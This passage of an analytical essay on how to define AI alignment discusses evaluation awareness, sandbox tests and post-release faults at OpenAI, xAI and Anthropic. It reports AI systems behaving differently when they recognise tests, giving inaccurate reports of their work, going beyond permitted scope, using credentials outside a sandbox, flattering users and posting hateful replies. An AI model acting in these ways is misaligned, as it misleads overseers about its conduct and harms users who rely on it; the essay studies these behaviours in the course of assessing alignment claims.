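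The bound fails if R includes a third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a task into pieces and combines the results. Map-reduce lowered safety overall, but its effects varied widely. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averages over models can also hide differences between them. The ReAct scaffold had a small average effect, but one Gemini model lost 2.3 points under it.

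Averages over settings have the same weakness. A model could work perfectly in 999 of 1,000 possible settings and always fail in the last. Its average failure rate would be 0.1 per cent, but a clinic using it in that last setting would see it fail every time. A bound has to cover the worst setting in R, or at least come with an estimate of how likely an operator is to be in it.

Whether such a bound is conceivable depends on the harm.

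| Harm | Could a test of the model support a bound? |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Yes. People can judge the output without knowing the context, though testers still have to try many prompts |
| Help with a task beyond the model's ability, such as designing a novel weapon | Yes, as long as no tools or prompts in R make up for the missing ability |
| An attempt to take control from the operators | In principle. It is bad in almost any setting, but testers can't safely give the model a real opportunity |
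| Wrong housing advice | Only for a narrow range, such as one city's law on one date |
| Phishing emails | No, unless the model refuses to write any emails |

A bound is most plausible when people can recognise the harm from the output alone, or when the model lacks an ability that the harm requires. It is least plausible when the harm depends on something the model never receives, such as the page behind a link. Tool use may help, because a model that builds the fake page as well as writing the email has more information, but a criminal can still divide the work between two conversations. And if people can download the weights and train them further, they can produce a new M that the old bound doesn't cover.

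### Models that recognise a test

Testers who sample settings also assume that the model treats a test like real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) makes clear that the term does not imply that models are conscious.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which used different transcripts, found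 scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether considering it affects their behavior. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Reports on the newest models suggest that models are recognising tests more often. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one model, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, as Help Net Security reports. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that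 within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

Anthropic also examined models' internal activity during its automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked signs that the model recognised a test to a choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

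The evidence about that effect is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick test in a single environment, and the author calls it very tentative. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused more harmful requests on those tests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which saying that they were in a test had little effect on what they did.

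The disagreement may arise partly because recognition takes several forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that these forms affect behaviour differently, so a single overall rate can mislead. A model can also change its behaviour without having a hidden aim. The paper on sycophancy towards researchers does not rule out scheming, but it suggests that models may be producing what they think the researchers expect. If so, some tests may make a model look worse than it is.

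Anthropic's own results show that an improvement is hard to interpret when models can recognise tests. In more than 1,800 scenarios, the company placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to restrict what they could reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The new model may be better behaved, or it may recognise more tests. Opus 5.5 had a sandbox rate of 3.3 per cent, although it recognised tests in the audits at almost the same rate as Mythos 5.1. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but this evidence is inconclusive because the sandbox and recognition rates come from different tests.

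This complicates the property view because the context C then includes how the model interprets its situation. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, testers can run many tests without observing how it would behave in deployment. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

The process view has the same problem at every level where people stage a test. A simulated clinic is closer to real use than a list of questions, but a model may still recognise it as a test, and the 2025 study found that models recognised tests of agents particularly well. Monitoring the real clinic avoids the need for a simulation, but a model may recognise monitoring too.

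Using a model's internal activity may help with this problem, which suits the property view better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could partly distinguish test prompts from real ones from the internal activity of each of six models. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Outside testers seldom have the access to a company's model that these methods require.

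### What the alternatives cost

Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to publish an alignment profile instead of a single score. A profile would include the level of the claim, the evidence about the model and its interactions, the scaffold, the context, and the combinations of M, S and C that the evidence supports. The housing office could write that its January results cover one model, under one prompt, answering tenants' questions about the city's law, and that nobody measured whether tenants could check the advice. This would give letting agents no grounds for treating the results as approval to rank applicants.

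Profiles take a lot of work. For the 180 transcripts, two coders gave 1,080 scores on three dimensions, and they did so twice. One round covering all eight dimensions in five contexts would take 14,400 scores, or 240 hours at a minute each. A new model or prompt could make much of that work out of date.

Tests with people require even more resources. Anthropic had experts use Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks with a 16-hour limit. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results for two groups of 16 participants, which could amount to 512 hours of expert time. Teams reported serious operational problems that came partly from the product and its tools, and not necessarily from the model. A test of the model alone could have missed them.

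Profiles may also make it harder to compare models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found no broad safety test that organisations apply consistently to leading models. The organisations use different judges, allow different numbers of attempts and report results in different ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that every developer could test with the same few scaffolds. Buyers could then compare models, but a standard scaffold might not match any product they use.

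An easier reform is to limit each claim to the level of its evidence. This would mainly burden developers, who would have to give up simple, attractive statements. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic itself has acknowledged that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model did better on tests someone built.

In Vishwarupe and colleagues' version of the rule, evidence from one level gives "only an upper bound" for claims about higher levels. This needs a correction, because a deployed system can do better than its model does alone. A scaffold can make up for a model's weakness as well as expose one. For example, the checking prompt raised Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00.

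Developers who monitor a model in use can see how it behaves there instead of inferring it from tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is much easier to detect afterwards than to prevent inside the model, since an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account. But developers can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers, and when they can monitor one, users give up some privacy. Companies also need to measure the right things. Clicks and repeat visits show whether a product is meeting the company's goals, but Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that these measures don't show whether users could check what the product told them.

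Monitoring also finds a fault only after someone has encountered it. If the housing assistant has 1,000 conversations a day, two of them contain a dangerous mistake, and staff read a random 2 per cent, they will find one of the mistakes every 25 days on average. By then, about 50 tenants will have received the bad advice.

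## What behaviour changes and rollbacks after release show

Three companies have published accounts of faults that reached their users, with enough dates to show how long each fault affected people before it was fixed. A fourth account describes a fault that testers caught before it reached users.

The views make different predictions about such cases. On the property view, either a fault lies in the weights or someone has used the model outside R, the range of settings that the tests covered. Good tests should catch serious faults before release, and behaviour inside R should stay acceptable while the weights stay the same. The maintenance thesis predicts that some faults will get past testing, especially after updates. People who monitor the product in use should find them, and returning to an earlier version should often fix them. On the relational thesis, behaviour can go from good to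 bad while the weights stay fixed, and users should often be the first to notice because they are part of the setting. The constitutive thesis implies that faults should be worse, or come back more often, where nobody outside the company can hold it to account.

These predictions are loose because a defender of the property view can say that any failure happened in a setting outside R, and a supporter of the relational thesis can describe any fault as a bad fit. The details of each case therefore matter more than the fact that something went wrong.

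### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became much more flattering. It also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training, so the name GPT-4o referred to several sets of weights.

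The new version did well on standard tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they complained about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

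OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and flattery makes people like replies more. A larger sample would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage and feedback had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the new model's system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

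The property view explains much of this. The new weights made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI did not need to define a new target. A suitable test could have stopped the release, and OpenAI later said it would add one.

Two details fit the process view better. Sunday's edit to the prompt improved the model's behaviour without changing its weights. OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Flattering someone about a poem does little harm, but flattering someone who is thinking of giving up their medication could be dangerous. The fault was in the weights, but how serious it was depended partly on how people's use of the product had changed.

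In August 2025 OpenAI reversed itself again, for nearly the opposite reason. When it launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users objected, mostly to losing a familiar manner, and some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. This seems to fit the relational thesis, since GPT-5 could meet every standard OpenAI had set and still suit these users badly.

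The return of GPT-4o is less clearly a correction. In April, OpenAI had concluded that users' approval had misled it, but in August it restored the model because users wanted it. Both decisions may have been right, because people can reasonably prefer a warm manner to a cool one. But a model can also help create the attachment that makes people want it back, much as Bob's recommendation system created his taste for conspiracy theories. We can therefore tell from complaints that users lost something they wanted, but not whether it was good for them.

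### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people's posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code outside the model brought some old instructions back into use. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

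To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what difference each makes. It blamed three lines instructing Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to go along with hate speech in a thread when it should have declined to reply or answered responsibly. The company then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

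If this account is right, changing the scaffold was enough to make a model with the same weights praise Hitler overnight, and removing the instructions was enough to stop it, as the relational thesis predicts. But the account comes from xAI, which would find it easier to blame old code than its model or policies.

Outsiders had already suggested other causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Experts whom Czopek consulted also pointed to Grok's training. One, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, noted that Grok learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories are common. He added that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change how such systems respond. These comments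 appeared on 10 July, before xAI gave its explanation, so they were not a response to it.

Both explanations could be true, but they put the fault in different places. If training left Grok ready to join in with extremists, the three lines exposed a weakness that was already there. Someone who holds the property view can say that a well-aligned model would refuse to copy a neo-Nazi's tone, even when given an ordinary instruction about style. Researchers could investigate by giving the same three lines to other companies' models. If those models behaved as badly, the lines would be mostly to blame.

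Grok's earlier failures raise the separate problem of controlling changes to a model's instructions. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added the line, and xAI removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised measures to stop employees from editing it without review. Less than two months later, an update to the surrounding code introduced bad instructions.

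In February and July, xAI quickly removed the text it blamed. To prevent the next bad instruction, a company also has to change how its staff make and check changes, and xAI's promise in May evidently did not cover every way a change could be made.

### Three changes around Claude

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands. In March 2026 users began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

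- **4 March:** Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. Long waits had made the program look frozen. Anthropic changed the default back on 7 April, after users said they would rather have better answers.
- **26 March:** Anthropic tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour by deleting the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program went on deleting it at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
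- **16 April:** Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. It removed the line on 20 April.

The third change was very similar to the eighty-word limit that the housing office added to its assistant's prompt. Both were sensible attempts to shorten replies, but they made the work worse.

Software that used Claude through Anthropic's API, which gives other developers direct access to the model, was unaffected. The same weights were therefore running in two scaffolds with a difference that users could notice, which makes Claude Code a real counterpart to the two clinics. It is better evidence than Grok in one respect, because affected users could be compared with unaffected users over the same period.

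The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. The three changes also affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline and were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic says the repairs were possible because users reported problems or posted reproducible examples.

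But testers had an advantage in finding the third fault. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline from the new prompt line. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If a model's completion rate fell from 70 to 67 per cent, a programmer who gave it 100 tasks a week would see about 33 failures instead of 30, and probably wouldn't notice the change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a company would need to run about 3,800 tasks with the line and as many without it, which few users could do.

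It is doubtful that these were failures of alignment. A model that has lost its notes may still be trying to do what the programmer wants, which is how Christiano defines alignment. In changing the effort level, Anthropic misjudged the tradeoff between speed and quality, but it had told users about the change inside the product. The case shows that a deployed system can get worse while its weights stay the same. This counts as worse alignment only if alignment includes how well the product serves its users, which is part of what the two views dispute.

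### A model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, but on 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in OpenAI's own testing than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes reported its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

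GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved, as it was less prone to "laziness", the industry's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to make a model persist through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The earlier faults also arose from attempts to improve something, such as GPT-4o's use of feedback or Claude Code's speed.

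Testers could recognise the decline partly because they had an earlier version to compare. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the version after Astra was worse at this.

This case most favours the property view, because testers examined a model, found bad dispositions and stopped its release. It also suggests that OpenAI had changed its practice. After the GPT-4o episode, the company promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other measures looked good. Seventeen months later it did so, although the released evidence doesn't show that the promise was the reason.

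However, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1's release. OpenAI may have reduced the problem enough to accept it, but the release still depended on the company's judgement of what was acceptable.

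Stopping a release also doesn't prevent every harm, because a model that can use the internet may harm outsiders while its developer is still studying it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI apologised on the day of the announcement for hacking Australian government websites in June, and Rai mentions an experimental model that had got into an Australian health database.

### How long each fault lasted

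The table counts days from the date of each change. "Days to notice" is the number of days until the company could see that something was wrong, if the company has given that date.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed | Days to notice | Days to repair | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights, through new rewards | Some testers in part, then OpenAI from usage and feedback | 3 | 5 | Maintenance thesis, and better tests before release |
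| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | The models on offer | Users | Under 1 | A few | Relational thesis, in part |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions, by xAI's account | xAI staff, and users who shared screenshots | Under 1 | Under 1 to disable it | Maintenance thesis, and relational thesis in part |
| Claude Code, effort | A default setting | Users | No exact date | 34 | Maintenance thesis |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Software around the model | Users | No exact date | 15 | Maintenance thesis, and relational thesis in part |
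| Claude Code, word limit | System prompt | Anthropic's wider tests, after users' complaints | 4 at most | 4 | Maintenance thesis, and relational thesis in part |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A new version of the model | OpenAI's testers | Before release | Successor released 50 days after the announcement | Testing before release |

Response times depended more on how obvious a fault was than on how serious it was. Undoing a change was usually easier than recognising the fault. Grok's posts were public and shocking, and xAI acted within a day. GPT-4o flattered people in private conversations, which they often enjoyed, and the problem took three days to become clear. Claude Code's users were programmers who could inspect the results, but its faults appeared inconsistently, and some lasted for weeks.

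### How far the cases support each view

The maintenance thesis fits these cases best. GPT-4o and Claude Code passed checks that their developers considered adequate, then got worse in use. The developers fixed both by monitoring the product and reversing a change, and something similar worked for Grok. But a rollback only restores an earlier version, which may have its own faults. OpenAI described the earlier GPT-4o as more balanced, but it was comparing that version with a very flattering one. The rollback also removed any improvements in the April update.

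Support for the relational thesis is more mixed. The Grok and Claude Code cases suggest that a scaffold can make a product worse even when the model's weights haven't changed, but defenders of the property view already accept this. Their judgement of the model depends on what R covers, as it did when the housing office edited its prompt. R should include such edits, because developers routinely rewrite system prompts. If it does, and if xAI's account is correct, Grok's model was never aligned over R and its earlier good behaviour was misleading. This conclusion is a judgement about whether a model is aligned, which the relational thesis says is impossible to make.

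The cases provide little evidence about the constitutive thesis. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in April 2025, and Anthropic has a trust whose members can choose directors. Yet xAI repaired its fault faster than either company, which suggests only that embarrassment can prompt a quick repair. Grok's repeated failures are better evidence for the thesis, because a company that had to answer to someone might have fixed its procedures after February. But ordinary engineering discipline might have been enough to fix them, without any public authority.

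Users' objections led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o for paying users and Anthropic to restore the higher default effort in Claude Code. But users had this influence as customers. Many of the people Grok insulted had never used it and had no subscription to cancel.

### Faults that leave no dates

All of these cases involve faults that somebody noticed, that the company could undo, and that it chose to describe in public. This makes repair times look shorter than they are. If half of all faults were noticed after three days and the other half never were, the published cases would still give an average of three days.

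Some faults are likely to stay hidden after release. Users who enjoy a little flattery won't report it, and in April 2025 OpenAI may have noticed only because the update flattered people so much. People who never see the conversation, like the applicants whom the letting agents ranked, have no way to complain. A model's false reports about its own work are also hard to catch in use, because users often rely on those reports to know what it did. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its users might have taken longer to notice a false report than Claude Code's users took to notice a forgetful assistant. Testers who can compare a model's report with a full record of its actions have an advantage over the public in detecting dishonesty.

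A rollback does not reverse the effects a change has already had. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o, but it could not take back the advice the newer version had given to angry or impulsive people over five days. Rolling back the housing assistant would likewise be too late for a tenant who had already missed a court date.

Even this limited remedy depends on who holds the weights. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic could change what nearly everyone used because they ran the models on their own computers or supplied the software around them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. It can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but downloaded copies will keep working, and their owners can remove the safeguards or train them further. A clinic or a housing office can still test and repair its own copy, but nobody can do this for every copy. The tests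 a developer runs before publishing the weights are therefore its last chance to keep a dangerous disposition from spreading.

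## Whether the wider definition hides the technical problem

Some people who study dangerous dispositions in models think the process view draws attention away from them by using "alignment" too widely. Their objection combines four arguments:

- The word comes to cover two questions, how to give a system any aim at all and which aim to give it, so progress on one can pass for progress on the other.
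- If a failure anywhere counts as misalignment, nobody can test the claim that a system is misaligned.
- Effort and money move from an unsolved technical problem to easier ones.
- Every social process for correcting AI relies on systems that report honestly, and honesty is a technical property.

### Six problems with one name

Wa Nkongolo, for example, describes a shift from "technical" to "sociotechnical" alignment as a sign of maturity, and says the goal is "no longer to align machines with individuals" but to align whole sociotechnical systems with collective welfare. Suppose the housing office lets tenants vote on what its assistant should aim for. Under this wider definition, the office has made progress on alignment. But the vote doesn't give the developer a better way to train that aim into a model, and people who hear that the city has "aligned" its assistant may not realise this.

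The confusion is older than the process view, however. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem":

- preventing AI agents that develop aims of their own from taking over
- making AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI good at the tasks that users or designers specify
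- making sure AI strengthens people's control over their lives
- teaching advanced AI agents what humans value
- making sure AI has good long-term effects on society

Many machine-learning researchers use "alignment" to mean reliability at specified tasks. People who worry about AI takeover often dismiss that work as ordinary product improvement labeled as safety. Both groups are concerned with technical work, so keeping social questions out of the definition would not resolve their disagreement. Grietzer wants each group to explain how it thinks reliability and takeover are related, for instance whether a model that performs tasks more reliably is also less likely to seize control.

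One reader of the essay defended the broad label by comparing it to "ethics", which covers several kinds of study but is still informative. That is a fair defence of "alignment" as the name of a field, but people also use "aligned" to judge products, and that use needs a more definite meaning.

### The Berkeley model

Grietzer mainly criticizes what the essay calls the Berkeley model of alignment, which developed in the late 2010s at CHAI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The model divides advanced AI systems into aligned ones, which have a human "utility function" (a rule that scores every outcome by how much people want it), and unaligned ones, which try to take over or eliminate humanity. If this division is right, teaching AI the correct utility function would both prevent a takeover and secure a good future.

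Grietzer criticises three assumptions behind this picture. The first is "content indifference", the idea that engineers can work out how to give AI an aim without knowing which aim people will choose. The second is that learning human values is the bottleneck. The third is that the social and economic context in which people build and use AI can be set aside.

Grietzer points out that people can be kind and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends want from life. Complete knowledge of human values therefore may not be necessary for good behaviour. It isn't sufficient either, because a system could understand what people value and not care. This second point helps the critics of the process view, because if a model can learn about human values without acting on them, getting it to care is still an unsolved technical problem.

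Grietzer argues that the effects of AI will depend on how a model combines with its training, prompt, interface and users' habits, and that markets, politics and bureaucracy will shape all of these. Peter Eckersley, the institute's late founder, feared that markets would favour powerful AI that maximises profit at the public's expense. Grietzer acknowledges that this concern applies only if companies have at least minimal control over advanced AI, because an AI that nobody controls won't serve a company's greed. The institute therefore expects the future of AI to depend on both technical safety engineering and better institutions.

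These criticisms do less damage to the property view than to the Berkeley model. Christiano's definition requires a system to try to do what its operator wants, not to learn a utility function for humanity. Grietzer also concedes that the Berkeley model no longer dominates technical research, though it still influences discussions of strategy. Grietzer doesn't endorse the wider definition, and is wary of adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one because that suggests good institutions should make people carry out a utility function chosen beforehand.

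### Aims that are harder to train

If content indifference were true, engineers could work on "how" while everyone else debated "which". There are several reasons to doubt it.

A training method may suit some aims better than others. Tenants' ratings of a model's advice are easy to collect, but training the model to help tenants stay in their homes would require finding out what happened to them months later and how much the advice contributed.

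Training a model for a narrow aim may also give it other traits. In a study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule for one narrow task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. How far bad behaviour spreads seems to depend on the task. In an experiment with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained a model on bad answers in one domain and tested it in others. The bad behaviour spread further for tasks on which the model had originally learned to give good answers reliably.

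Anthropic applies similar reasoning to well-intentioned training in its constitution for Claude. Training Claude to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't serve them, might teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. The housing office's rule about lawyers could have the same side effect. But Anthropic presents this only as a risk, and *An Emergent Mirage* casts doubt on how robust the broad effects of narrow training are.

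The method can also determine what an aim means in practice. *How to specify an alignment target*, an essay from the blog Working Through AI, gives the example of an early Anthropic assistant meant to be "helpful and harmless". Anthropic wrote no detailed specification, so those words got their meaning largely from crowd workers' ratings and the other training data. Anthropic later wrote a constitution, but its *Claude’s new constitution* says the need to use the document in training shaped how the company wrote it.

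Finally, people have to decide whether anyone may change the aim later. The essay on alignment targets distinguishes a fixed target, such as a constitution that never changes, from a fully dynamic one, which people can revise whenever they like. Only a dynamic target requires an AI that accepts revisions, so a political decision to let future generations change the aim affects what engineers have to build.

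A hypothetical calculation shows how much the two questions depend on each other. Suppose the city can try to give its assistant one of two aims, and a failed attempt is worth nothing.

| Aim | Value if training succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give accurate advice and refer evictions to a lawyer | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Serve each tenant's long-term interests | 12 | 30% | 3.6 |

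The city would prefer the second aim if both were equally easy to train, but with these odds it should choose the first. To choose sensibly, it needs to know how well engineers can train each one. A vote can't change the second aim's 30 per cent chance of success, and that aim becomes the better choice only if technical work raises the chance above 75 per cent.

People therefore shouldn't answer the two questions in isolation, as the process view holds. But its critics are right that they are still two questions, and that using one word for both makes it easy to overlook the technical one.

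### When every failure counts

Suppose a tenant who used the assistant loses her home. The model may have failed to mention the lawyer, the office's word limit may have left no room to do so, or the lawyer may not have answered the phone. Perhaps nobody had asked tenants what help they needed. As Großmann warned, a word that covers all of these doesn't explain what went wrong. A claim that the assistant was "misaligned" is also nearly impossible to refute, because people who know something went wrong can usually find a fault somewhere.

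The best answer comes from LaCroix's three axes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. A critic who uses them has to say whether the failure concerns the system's objectives, what people could see and verify, or whose interests counted. A claim this specific can be shown to be wrong, especially if it also names a cause. If someone blames the word limit, the office can remove it, keep the same model and check whether the model now includes the lawyer. If the model still leaves out the lawyer under many prompts, the word limit was not the main cause.

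But parts of LaCroix's account make the objection harder to answer. He says misalignment emerges whenever people and an AI system have unequal information. Nobody fully understands how a large model works, so on this wording every large model is misaligned to some degree. He also argues that it is impossible in principle to measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives. He reasons that if we could measure the gap between what we want and what a system optimises, we could use that measure to give the system a better objective.

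That may be true of the whole gap, but people can detect part of it without measuring the rest. OpenAI could decide to test for sycophancy without a complete theory of good conversation. The objection therefore holds only when someone calls something "misaligned" without naming a fault and a way to check for it. Defenders of the property view need to be just as specific when they blame a failure on a setting outside R.

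A broad definition can also have clear limits. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project counts as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They answer the charge that this definition is trivial by listing work it excludes, such as research on whether power is legitimate or on transparency as valuable in itself. On their definition, much of what is central to the constitutive thesis would be important but would not be safety research.

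### What 281 papers mean by alignment

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) surveyed how researchers use the word. They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, for papers published between 2022 and early August 2025 that matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "moral" and "feedback", and found 1,089. They used software to help remove papers on other topics, and three master's students read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790. The students judged that 497 were about alignment and that 291 of these had a social side. Dönmez and Falenska analysed 281 of the 291, leaving out ten that weren't only about text.

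Even deciding which papers were about alignment was difficult. In a first trial with 50 papers, agreement between pairs of students averaged a kappa of only 0.55. It rose to 0.80 in a second trial, after the students discussed their disagreements.

Software then grouped the papers by the terms in their abstracts.

| What alignment means in these papers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimising a model for people's preferences | 75 |
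| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping to safety limits, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Matching human values | 28 |
| Fitting a particular user | 25 |
| Making acceptable moral judgements | 22 |
| Working well across languages | 21 |
| Being factual and consistent | 17 |
| Fitting different cultures | 16 |

The students also labelled the model behaviour that each paper aimed for. The most common label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers, or about a quarter. Some of those papers may describe that behaviour in the main text, which the students did not read for this purpose.

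Some of this research still takes the property view. Dönmez and Falenska say the safety papers often treat alignment as a "system property" that must hold even when users try to get around it, and that some work on values treats a model's values as fairly stable. They say the 25 papers on particular users instead treat alignment as "interactional and situated". They don't count how many of the 281 papers take each view.

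Critics of the wider definition can point out that 69 papers have no clear target and that no group of papers is about hidden aims or loss of control. Supporters of the process view can reply that the largest group is about optimisation, so researchers with social concerns have not abandoned technical work. Neither side should rely heavily on the survey, because Dönmez and Falenska chose the label "sociotechnical" for these papers. The stem "sociotech" appeared in only four abstracts in the archive over this period, so few of the researchers were knowingly adopting a wider definition.

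### Easier problems and the money for them

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that how people define a field affects who gets funding and which experts politicians consult. They think a broad definition of safety would be good for research on both catastrophes and everyday harms. A model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing them, so work on one problem may help with the other. They also deny that research on catastrophic risks would lose out unfairly. It would no longer get priority automatically, but it would still get priority if it was the best way to reduce harm.

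This reply assumes that funders can recognise the best work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical research on existing systems is much easier to do and assess. Suppose a fund supports ten teams that study faults in present products and ten that study how to detect hidden aims. After two years, eight teams in the first group and two in the second have a clear result, and the fund renews only their grants. If it divides the other ten grants in the same proportion, it will support 16 teams on present faults and 4 on hidden aims, although nobody decided that hidden aims mattered less.

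The fund could prevent this by keeping two budgets with different names, which is a practical reason to have separate terms. But a narrow definition can also steer attention in a way that suits companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if "safety" means only future catastrophes, companies can talk about it while resisting effective regulation.

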